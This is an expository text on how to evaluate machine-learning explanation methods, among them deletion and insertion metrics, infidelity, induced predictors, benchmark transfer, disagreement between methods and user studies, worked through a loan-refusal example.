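Suppose the model is 0.9 confident that it should refuse a second applicant. This applicant has slightly above-average debt, nine credit cards and two missed payments. Method A ranks debt first, then cards, then missed payments. Method B ranks cards first, then missed payments, then debt. The file must have a number for every feature, so the evaluator "removes" a feature by replacing its value with another. The table gives the model's confidence when the replacements are zeros and when they are a typical applicant's values.

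| Filled with | Method | Start | One removed | Two removed | Three removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Zeros | B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Typical values | A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Typical values | B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.53 |

A scores better when the fill is zeros, and B scores better when it is typical values. This applicant's debt is close to typical but far from zero, so debt seems to matter more when the fill is zero. The number of cards seems to matter more when the fill is a typical value, because this model treats an applicant with no cards as nearly as risky as one with nine. Both fills are reasonable, but typical values fit better if the letter is meant to explain how the applicant differs from a typical one.

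Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same instability in real networks. They scored more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the deletion ranking changed substantially with the fill. They also proved that the choice of fill matters for linear models, where filling with zeros favours a group of methods that includes integrated gradients and RISE, while adding random noise favours the gradient and SmoothGrad. For example, in the linear model $3x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 4, 5), zeroing $x_2$ changes the output more than zeroing $x_1$, but adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the output three times as much for $x_1$ as for $x_2$.

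For insertion, the evaluator starts from an empty input, adds features in order of importance, and again takes the area under the curve, but higher is better. Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels by replacing them with a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what was in a small blurred patch. For insertion they started from a blurred photograph, because the classifier might mistake an oval patch on a plain background for a balloon.

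The two metrics also favour different kinds of explanation. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion, where secondary details help the classifier recognise the object. The paper recommends deletion because the altered images stay closer to the original. Its own method scores best on deletion, but later evidence supports the argument.

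### Infidelity and sensitivity

Deletion uses only the order of the features. An explanation that gives missed payments slightly more weight than debt gets the same score as one that gives them forty times as much. Infidelity, a metric from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, tests the weights themselves. The evaluator subtracts a random change $I$ from the input $x$, uses the explanation $\Phi$ to predict how far the output will fall, and squares the error:

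$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

For the linear model, the gradient (3, 1, 0) predicts every change in output exactly, so its infidelity is zero. The contributions at (1, 2, 5) are 3, 2 and 0, and they predict changes less accurately. If the evaluator lowers $x_2$ by 1, they predict a fall of 2, but the output falls by 1. Dividing each contribution by its input gives the gradient again and removes the error. Yeh and colleagues advise evaluators to compare these two kinds of explanation separately.

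They also proved that several existing methods are optimal for infidelity, each under its own choice of $I$. The gradient is the best explanation when the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time. Occlusion, which measures how far the output falls when a feature is missing, is best when one feature at a time is set to zero. SHAP's values are best under a particular distribution over groups of features. The evaluator's choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best. A lender could at least choose changes that matter to its applicants, such as paying off part of a debt.

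For stability, the same paper proposes max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a small distance $r$ of the input:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(f, y) - \Phi(f, x)\|$$

An older variant divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs. In practice the evaluator samples nearby inputs and takes the largest value, which can be lower than the true maximum but never higher. The gradient and the contributions are both correct explanations of the linear model, but with a radius of 0.1 the gradient scores 0, because it is the same everywhere, and the contributions score 0.3, because they grow with the inputs.

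An explanation that never changes, whatever the input, gets the best possible sensitivity score. Yeh and colleagues call such an explanation vacuous and recommend lowering sensitivity only as far as faithfulness allows. In their experiments, averaging a method's explanations over nearby inputs usually lowered both sensitivity and infidelity, so low sensitivity and faithfulness don't always conflict.

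### Inputs the model has never seen

Altered inputs can lower a model's output simply because they differ from the data it was trained on, so ROAR retrains the model on altered inputs. A lender evaluating its own deployed model can't do this, because retraining would produce a different model. Unrealistic inputs, such as a loan file with a mortgage but no income, can therefore still distort the lender's results.

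Picard and colleagues measured how strange the altered images were by their distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. This also explains why insertion rankings hardly changed with the fill. Whatever the starting image, the explanation that most quickly turned it back into something the network could recognise ranked first. The stable ranking therefore reflects how the network handles strange images more than which explanation is faithful.

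They also found that, among the fills in common use, those that removed more information produced stranger images. A generative model can paint in a realistic replacement, but it can also put back what the evaluator is trying to remove. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will fill the gap with snow again.

Their remedy is to search for an image that produces zero activation in the layer just before the network's output, so it contains nothing the network can use to choose a class. Filling with this image gave a better balance than the standard fills. The method requires access to the network's internals and a separate search for each network, and the search may not find the best image. A lender with tabular data and a rented model has to do something simpler, such as filling each gap with a value from another real applicant. Every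 number in the altered file is then realistic, although the combination may not be.

### Features that stand in for each other

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) note in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* that correlated features are another known failure case for deletion. In the loan file with duplicate bureau records, the model's score for refusal was 0.9 with the debts and at least one record, 0.8 with the records alone and 0.3 with the debts alone. Suppose it is 0.2 with neither. If an explanation ranks one bureau's record first, the debts second and the other record third, the score starts at 0.9 and is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 after the successive deletions, which gives an area of 0.75. An explanation that ranks the debts first gets 0.72 and is rated better because its area is lower, although the model relies far more on the missed payments.

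Removing both records together solves this. The areas become 0.43 for an explanation that ranks the records first and 0.68 for one that ranks the debts first. Yeh and colleagues remove whole squares from photographs for a similar reason, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Grouping works well for exact copies, but income and debt overlap only partly, and there is no obvious rule for when to treat such features as one. The grouped score also can't show which bureau's record the model uses, which might matter to an applicant who wants to correct a mistake.

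### Scores without a pass mark

A deletion score of 0.45 can't be judged good or bad on its own. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a clear threshold, and results from *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) suggest that this is because scores depend on the images used. LIME's average deletion score was 0.051 on ImageNet photographs and 0.388 on handwritten digits. With a threshold of 0.1, LIME would pass on the photographs, where the best methods scored 0.014, but every method would fail on the digits, where the best score was 0.120. Evaluators also differ in how much of each image they alter. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most alter every pixel, but some studies stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

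A method's score can be compared with that of a random explanation. For the second applicant, with zeros as the fill, suppose that removing missed payments alone takes the confidence to 0.7, and removing them together with debt takes it to 0.35. The average area across the six possible orders is then 0.52. Method A, at 0.45, is better than a random order. Method B, at 0.58, is worse, which we could not tell from its score alone.

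Published methods can also score below random explanations. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores for four networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. On one network, RISE scored 0.546, random explanations 0.233, and occlusion only 0.154. Occlusion and the gradient multiplied by the input each scored below random on three of the four networks. Picard and colleagues proved both methods optimal for linear models when missing inputs are filled with zeros, so the low scores may reflect a poor match between method and metric as much as poor explanations.

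A method that beats a random explanation has found something, but not necessarily enough for a letter to an applicant. The comparison also doesn't remove the effects of the fill values or correlated features, because the random explanation is tested on inputs altered in the same way.

### Metrics as targets

Some developers build the metric into the method. Counterfactuals tell an applicant what would have to change for a different decision, and Stefanowski points out that many methods for generating them include the usual quality criteria in the function they minimise. A method that searches for the smallest change will score well on the size of the change. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* adds the insertion and deletion metrics to the training of the model itself.

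Economists call this risk Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains how this can happen without any cheating. Researchers validate a score on the methods that exist at the time. Later methods, built to raise that score, may be so different that a higher score no longer means a better explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrates the problem for explanations that pick out words in a text. Simple tricks raised the scores considerably, in some cases almost to the maximum, without making the explanations more faithful.

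That paper accepts optimising a metric in principle, but argues that scores on these explanation metrics can rise without any real advance in the methods. By contrast, trying to lower the error rate on ImageNet led to real advances in computer vision, and a good benchmark should reward that kind of effort. A practical precaution for a lender is to judge a method on at least one metric that its developers did not optimise. This helps less when the metrics are closely related, since a method tuned for deletion will probably also do well on other metrics that remove features.

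### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

A newer proposal scores explanations without altering any inputs. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reason that if an explanation method really describes how a model uses its features, someone should be able to predict the model's outputs from the explanations. They turn the explanations into one curve $c_j$ per feature, add the curves up, and check the result against the model $f$ on cases they held back:

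$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j) \qquad\qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x (f(x) - g(x))^2}{\sum_x (f(x) - \bar{f})^2}$$

A score of 1 means the rebuilt predictor $g$ matches the model exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always giving the model's average output $\bar{f}$. To get a curve from SHAP, the evaluator explains many past applicants, sorts them by debt into 20 groups, and averages the SHAP values for debt in each group. If the average output is 0.80, and applicants like the refused one typically get −0.15 for debt, −0.20 for missed payments and +0.05 for income, the rebuilt prediction is 0.50, compared with the model's actual output of 0.45.

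The metric would not work if it summed each past applicant's SHAP values before averaging across similar applicants. SHAP values always sum to the model's output minus its average output, so invented values with the same totals would score just as well.

Selbæk and Hammer tested four methods on 13 real datasets, including wine quality, spam and diabetes, with four types of model and 20 random splits of the data. SHAP scored 0.798 and LIME 0.540. Partial dependence, which plots the model's average output when one feature is set to the same value in every case, scored 0.702, and a related method, accumulated local effects (ALE), scored 0.713. When they shuffled the values along each curve, which kept the sizes of the effects but matched them to the wrong feature values, every method scored below zero.

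They also checked how much of the scores came from the averaging step. Applying it to the model's own outputs, without using any explanation method, gave 0.781 in a version of the test that allows each curve to be rescaled. SHAP (0.823), ALE (0.806) and partial dependence (0.805) scored slightly higher. LIME scored 0.762, so the averaging step alone reproduced the model better than LIME's explanations did.

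Selbæk and Hammer also tested the metrics themselves, which is the most useful part of the study for someone choosing a metric. They damaged explanations by known amounts and measured how often each metric gave the intact version the better score, where guessing would give 0.5. Faithfulness correlation resets random groups of features to their averages and correlates the change in output with each group's total weight. Complexity is the entropy from the start of this section, and sparseness is the Gini index.

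| Metric | Mild noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Induced predictor | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Damaged explanations usually scored better than intact ones on complexity and sparseness, because noise tends to inflate a few features, which concentrates the weight. Neither metric was meant to measure faithfulness, but a lender that assumed the most compact explanations were the best would often pick damaged ones. The shuffled curves usually scored better on infidelity, although the researchers tried only one kind of perturbation, and infidelity depends heavily on that choice. Max-sensitivity did well because both kinds of damage make explanations unstable.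 The test did not include an explanation that never changes, which would have scored better than the intact one on this metric.

The new metric did about as well as faithfulness correlation, and the small difference between them could be chance. The test may favour the new metric, since the researchers damaged the same curves that it uses. The metric also adds up separate curves, so it can't reproduce the combined effect of features such as the refused applicant's debts and missed payments, which lowered the output by more together than they did separately. When features are independent, partial dependence gives the best possible sum, so its shortfall shows how much of the model's behaviour depends on such combinations. This doesn't hold when features are correlated, and on the real datasets 48% of the other methods' results were higher than partial dependence's.

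A lender can check for the problem by rescaling the curves with a regression. On artificial data with independent features, rescaling partial dependence curves barely improved the score, but when the features had a correlation of 0.85, it improved the score by 4% for a random forest and 59% for a neural network. The metric measures a method's performance over many applicants, so a high score doesn't guarantee that any particular letter is right.

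Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation that spreads its information over forty features could score well and still be useless to a practitioner. Stefanowski makes the broader point that explanations that satisfy automatic measures aren't always useful or even correct. A lender whose explanations score well on several of these metrics has reason to believe that its letters describe the model it uses. But only tests with loan officers and refused applicants can show whether the explanations help officers catch more of the model's mistakes and help applicants work out what to change.

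## Whether a ranking of methods carries over to a particular application

A lender may prefer to start from a published ranking of explanation methods because scoring a dozen of them on its own model takes time. Suppose a researcher has tested two methods on four models. Method A scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, and method B scores 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. A has the higher average, 0.675 to 0.625, but B is the better choice for an application whose model resembles the fourth.

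A lender that doesn't know whether its model resembles the fourth has to weigh the odds. Compared with B, A gains 0.2 on models like the first three and loses 0.4 on models like the fourth. If $p$ is the probability that the lender's model is like the fourth, A is the better bet when

$$0.2(1-p) > 0.4p, \quad \text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The published average gives the fourth kind of model a weight of 1/4 only because one in four of the models the researcher included was of that kind. The ranking is therefore more useful if the order of the methods rarely reverses between settings, or if the lender can predict where it will.

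### Images and 3D data

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, measured on a large scale whether a ranking of methods carries over. Their benchmark, LATEC, scores 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, six for stability and three for compactness. It covers three datasets each of flat images, 3D medical scans and point clouds (objects stored as sets of points in space), with three network architectures for each type of data. Some methods work only on some architectures or data, which leaves 7,560 combinations.

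Raw scores from different metrics have no common scale, so Klein and colleagues compare ranks. For each metric, they take each method's median score on every pairing of dataset and model, average the medians for each method, and rank the methods by these averages. They then report each method's average rank across metrics and how much those ranks vary.

Some methods rank very differently depending on the metric. On images, occlusion came second of 17 on one faithfulness metric and sixteenth on another. Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics' ranks for a method varied significantly less than random ranks would. For occlusion, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of GradCAM) on images, they did so in only about 27% of cases. The metrics agreed far more often on some other methods, including KernelSHAP, but they mostly ranked KernelSHAP poorly, with a median faithfulness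 rank of 15.

Metrics can also agree because they share a flaw. The three compactness metrics hardly ever disagreed, and they scored GradCAM and related methods as complex, although these methods usually highlight a few connected regions. Klein and colleagues point out that all three metrics treat each pixel separately, regardless of whether the highlighted pixels are next to each other.

Within one type of data, the rankings changed little between datasets or architectures, even though the metrics disagreed with one another. GradCAM and its relatives were an exception, since their ranks varied more between architectures. This fits the chest X-ray results of Elangovan and Ting, who used two such methods. LRP was another exception, because its rules have to change for transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

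The rankings changed a lot between types of data. LIME's median faithfulness rank was 16 of 17 on images, but on point clouds it had the best average rank of the 14 methods tested. Klein and colleagues recommend trying Expected Gradients first, a method that averages integrated gradients over many baselines. It ranked consistently high on faithfulness and stability, though it came last on all three compactness metrics on images.

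This ranking is relevant evidence for a hospital with a new network for retina scans, because LATEC includes retina scans and the usual kinds of network. It is much weaker evidence for a lender, because LATEC includes no tables of applicant data.

### Scanned documents

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods, using 17 metrics and eight datasets, on four models that read documents such as forms, receipts and letters. Two of the models use only the text, a third also uses the text's position on the page, and the fourth adds the page image. Several faithfulness metrics ranked the methods in similar orders. Five of them correlated strongly with one another, and a sixth correlated moderately with those five (around 0.5 to 0.65).

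This appears to contradict LATEC partly because the two studies measured agreement differently. Saifullah and colleagues correlated whole rankings, which can be similar even if the metrics rank one or two methods very differently. Klein and colleagues looked at each method separately. The metrics in DocXEval also had more in common, because nearly all those that remove parts of the document replaced them with the same values. Infidelity instead added random noise, and it didn't correlate with the other faithfulness metrics.

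Saifullah and colleagues judged infidelity unreliable in this setting because it gave almost all the methods nearly identical scores. They rejected a second metric, monotonicity, for a similar reason. Its score is 1 if the model's output changes steadily as features are altered in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. Even a little noise can produce a 0, so most of the scores were 0.

They also checked which differences in rank could be due to chance. On many metrics, methods that ranked far apart were statistically indistinguishable, which the ranking alone would not show. For example, KernelSHAP ranked above integrated gradients on completeness, which measures whether the contributions add up to the right total, but the difference was not statistically significant.

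Occlusion was the most faithful method overall on DocXEval's documents but ranked around the middle on LATEC's images. The type of data and the design of the test may each explain some of this difference. Most of DocXEval's faithfulness metrics replace parts of the document, much as occlusion does, and they used the same replacement values as the explanation methods.

Even the methods that did best gave conflicting results for the same model. When one model sorted scanned pages into types such as letters and budgets, raw attention weights suggested that it relied mostly on the image of the page, while integrated gradients suggested that it relied mostly on the text. Saifullah and colleagues advise using a method with established faithfulness, but both of these methods ranked high, so the ranking doesn't show which result is right.

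### Rankings of predictors

Rankings carried over better in a study of medical prediction. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, rebuilt 12 algorithms that predict events from patients' records and tested them on four groups of tasks, two for each of two hospital datasets. For each dataset, one group had ten tasks written by experts, such as predicting death or organ failure, and the other had ten that a computer generated by picking a random medical code and a random time limit.

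Researchers compared every pair of algorithms by average performance and checked whether the same one won in different groups. The winner was the same for 76% to 92% of pairs, depending on which groups were compared. Between the random tasks and the expert tasks within one dataset, MIMIC-IV, it was the same for 91% of pairs. The same algorithm ranked first in all four groups and the same three ranked last, while the order of the algorithms in between varied more.

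Rankings on individual tasks were less predictable. On the expert tasks, 15.2% of the comparisons between pairs of algorithms in one dataset and 16.7% in the other went against the group's average, compared with 8.3% and 10.9% on the random tasks. Twelve algorithms form 66 pairs, so a typical expert task reversed the order of about ten.

The study compared predictors, not explanations. Because patient deaths are recorded, Pollet and McDermott could score every algorithm with one standard measure of accuracy. There is usually no such record to score explanations of a deployed model against. The study therefore shows that rankings can carry over when there is an agreed measure of success, but not that rankings of explanation methods do.

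Pollet and McDermott still consider expert-written tasks essential for deployment decisions, because a hospital deploys an algorithm for a particular task and the expert tasks departed from the average more often than the random ones. With only two datasets, they describe their conclusions across datasets as preliminary.

Six clinical tasks appeared in both datasets. The algorithms' rankings at the two hospitals were more alike when the tasks were the same (an average rank correlation of 0.60) than when they were different (0.44). A result for the same task at another hospital may therefore be more informative than an average over many tasks.

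### Why explanation methods disagree

Practitioners often find that explanation methods contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They cared most about the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the result. Almost all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable.

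Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{FeatureAgreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared top features that both methods put in the same position. If one method ranks an applicant's debt first and credit cards second, and another ranks cards first and missed payments second, their feature agreement for the top two is 0.5 and their rank agreement is 0. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of responses about how to resolve a disagreement were either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or an admission of having no answer.

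One reason for the disagreement is that the methods approximate the model differently. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, the gradient and integrated gradients, all fit a simple model to the complex one around the case being explained. The methods differ in the set of altered inputs used for the fit, which the paper calls the neighbourhood, and in how they measure the mismatch between the two models.

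For example, take a model with one feature, $f(x) = x^2$, at $x = 1$. The gradient is 2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives a contribution of 1, which is an average slope of 1 between 0 and 1. If $x$ rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.21. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.20 and the average slope predicts 0.10, so the gradient is more accurate. If an evaluator instead sets $x$ to zero, the output falls by 1. The average slope predicts this exactly, while the gradient predicts a fall of 2.

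Han and colleagues prove that something like this always happens when the model is more complex than the explanation. Write $\mathcal{G}$ for the class of simple models that an explanation can use and $\ell$ for the mismatch between a simple model and $f$. The distance

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x)$$

is the worst error of the best simple model. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. They call this a "no free lunch" theorem. It assumes that the mismatch is zero only when the simple model reproduces $f$ throughout the neighbourhood. If $f$ is itself in $\mathcal{G}$, as when a linear explanation describes a linear model, the distance is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. It also doesn't say whether the bad neighbourhood contains any inputs that a user would care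 about.

Their experiments suggest that the ranking of methods often depends on how the evaluators alter the inputs. They used neural networks trained on two tables of data, one on life expectancy and the other on 9,871 applications for home equity credit. When the evaluators set features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best. When they added random noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Picard and colleagues proved a similar split for linear models, but here it also appeared in neural networks and in data much like a lender's. A lender reading a benchmark should therefore check how the evaluators altered the inputs before looking at which method won.

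### Limits on general-purpose attribution

Other theoretical results concern how much an attribution can reveal about a model, no matter how carefully it is computed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the features' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

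Suppose a refused applicant asks whether a higher income would help, and the model uses only income. Its output is 0.40 at a reference income of $30,000 and 0.55 at the applicant's income of $50,000, so the attribution to income is +0.15. One model's output could rise steadily through these two values and continue rising past $50,000. Another's could rise to 0.70 at $45,000 and then fall, passing 0.55 at $50,000. The attribution is the same for both models, although a small raise would help the applicant under the first and hurt under the second.

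Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist very generally. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near an input. Let sensitivity and specificity be the lowest rates of correct answers over all models with one behaviour and all models with the other. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which is no better than a coin flip. The theorem makes two main assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, with some of the baseline lying outside the range in question. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

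This result describes the worst case over all such models, but a lender has only one model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They tested how accurately each method's explanations could be used to tell whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on the images.

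SHAP can still be right about how the model's output for the applicant differs from a reference, but these results show that a good score on that question is poor evidence about what the applicant should change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. For example, a lender can resubmit the applicant's file with a higher income and see how the output changes. Harder questions need many more queries. Checking whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an image model could take about 20,000.

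*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts an explanation as informative if it tells the user something about the model that the output alone does not. Common methods fail even this test when there are no assumptions about the model, or only weak ones. The paper also conjectures that only models that are already simple can have useful explanations of this kind for every input.

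Retraining a model can also change how an explanation ranks its features. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of strongly correlated features, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, can be faithful to each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and put every pair of features in order. The main assumption is that some equally good models rank the two features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking then has to put income first for one model and second for the other, so it can't be the same for both. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer and found unstable rankings after retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets.

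A lender explaining one deployed model doesn't have to give up faithfulness, because the result concerns a ranking that must hold for several models. But if the lender retrains every quarter, the main reason given in its refusal letters may change even if the applicants and the explanation method stay the same. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging each feature's importance over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. This gives a more stable account of which features models trained on the data tend to use, but it is less suitable for a refusal letter, which has to explain the one model that made the decision.

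### What a claim of transfer should require

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes grading explanation methods on five tiers of evidence, called TRUST.

| Tier | What it requires | What a lender might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | An accurate model and a faithful explanation that is relevant to its users | Check that the reasons reflect the credit model and matter to applicants |
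| 2. Epistemic grounding | Efficient review by independent experts, with safeguards against bias | Mix random reasons with real ones and have credit experts judge them blind |
| 3. Semantic understanding | Stable explanations that different groups understand in the same way | Check that officers and applicants read "high debt" alike |
| 4. Scope transferability | Evidence from many tasks and a clear statement of where the method applies | Look for tests on many kinds of credit data |
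| 5. Prospective validation | Real-world tests of actions that the explanation suggests | See whether applicants who follow the advice are later approved |

The fourth tier, which bears on rankings, calls for tests on at least dozens of diverse tasks, a description of where the method works, and controlled tests with known right answers. By this standard, LATEC's nine datasets and DocXEval's eight are too few, even though both studies cover many combinations. LATEC also leaves out tests with known answers.

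Sanchez and Yu grade four methods, and none receives the top grade, "Robust", on the fourth tier. The strongest overall, iterative random forest, looks for combinations of features that recur across many decision trees. It receives only "Partial" on that tier, after studies of fruit fly development, RNA splicing and heart disease. Yu helped develop all four methods, so hostility to them is unlikely to explain the low grades. TRUST is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that methods with higher grades transfer better. A method could also be tested on the required "dozens" of similar tasks without any of them covering a lender's case.

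### When a ranking is enough

A benchmark ranking is good evidence for an application when the benchmark used the same type of data and a similar model, and altered the inputs in a way that matches the user's question. The top method should also lead in most of the individual settings, by more than chance would explain, and on several metrics that don't all work the same way. A hospital choosing a method for retina scans might find a benchmark that nearly meets these conditions, and could then adopt the top method after a brief check on its own network.

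If any of these conditions fails, the ranking gives only a shortlist. The lender could take two or three methods that did well on tabular data, not all using the same neighbourhood, and score them on its own model and applicants. If the metrics still disagree, the lender has to decide which of them matter for its purpose.

A lender should also be careful about ruling out methods. KernelSHAP did badly on both images and documents, but the reason Saifullah and colleagues give may not apply to a lender. Their documents had up to hundreds or thousands of features, and KernelSHAP had only 200 samples to estimate the effects of an enormous number of feature combinations. A credit model with ten features has 1,024 combinations, few enough for the lender to try them all.

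## Whether a good score means a useful explanation

A lender that tests several explanation methods on its own credit model may find that one scores best on a given metric. But the lender can't tell from that score whether loan officers make better decisions with that method's explanations than with another's, or with none. Researchers have looked for such benefits by asking people to predict a model's outputs, rate its explanations, or make decisions with its help, and the results often disagree.

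### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran an early large test with 1,150 people recruited online. They reasoned that someone who understands a classifier should predict its outputs on new images, including its mistakes. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice. Some participants also saw an explanation with each study image. No one saw explanations while predicting, because an explanation can give away the answer.

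The usefulness score compares the accuracy of people who studied $K$ images with explanations, $\psi^{(K)}$, with that of people who studied the same images without them, $\psi^{(0)}$:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\bigr)}$$

A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. In one test, people who had studied GradCAM maps correctly predicted 85.7% of the outputs, while people without explanations predicted 66.2%, a ratio of 1.29. An overall score combines the results of the three tests.

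Participants were tested in one of three scenarios. In the first, they had to notice a classifier's bias toward using the background to tell huskies from wolves. In the second, they had to learn the strategy a classifier used to sort leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. In the third, they had to work out why a classifier confused two kinds of fox. In the husky and fox scenarios, the classifier had misclassified half the images shown, so knowing the animals was no help.

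| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The last row is a control that highlights visually striking regions without using the classifier, in case any extra picture makes people pay more attention. GradCAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation for the huskies, as were the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

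Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with faithfulness, as measured by deletion. The relationship was weak and possibly inverse, since some of the least useful methods for the huskies and leaves had among the best deletion scores. Six methods and three datasets are too few to confirm an inverse relationship. Deletion scores also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, so the problem may be the metric more than faithfulness itself. Still, deletion would have been a poor way to choose a method for these participants.

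Deletion scores also could not explain the failure on the foxes, because the methods scored no worse there than elsewhere. The visual similarity between the two classes' highlighted regions was a better predictor. A heat map can show that the ear mattered but not whether its width or its pointed tip did, and a more faithful map would have the same limitation. This is probably less of a problem for explanations of tabular data, because a feature such as missed payments has a name and a value.

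### Ratings of counterfactuals

Other researchers compare metrics with people's opinions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) showed 167 laypeople a total of 85 counterfactuals from models that predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, a person's weight category, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each participant rated 12 of them on whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings correlated so strongly that the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

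They compared the ratings with seven common metrics, such as the number of features changed and the distance from the original case. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (0.31). The trust score measures whether the altered case lies closer to examples of its new class than to examples of any other. The other metrics' correlations were all between −0.1 and 0.1.

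Correlations within a single dataset were sometimes stronger, but they differed between datasets. The diversity metric, which is higher when the changed features are less related to each other, correlated negatively with several ratings for mushrooms and positively for weight. For heart disease, no metric had a significant correlation. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted fewer changes for mushrooms and richer explanations for weight. But they used ratings from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no" and don't mention reversing them, so the preferences may have been the opposite. In either case, people tended to rate high-diversity counterfactuals better on one of these two datasets and worse on the other.

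Combining metrics generally predicted people's ratings poorly, although evaluators often report several in the hope that together they cover what people care about. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics in five kinds of predictive model, and measured how well each predicted the ratings of counterfactuals held back from training. Linear regression averaged an $R^2$ of −1.25 and random forests, the best of the five, averaged −0.47, so on average both did worse than guessing the mean rating every time. For satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the example the paper examines most closely, the best random forest reached 0.33 with three metrics, and adding more made it worse.

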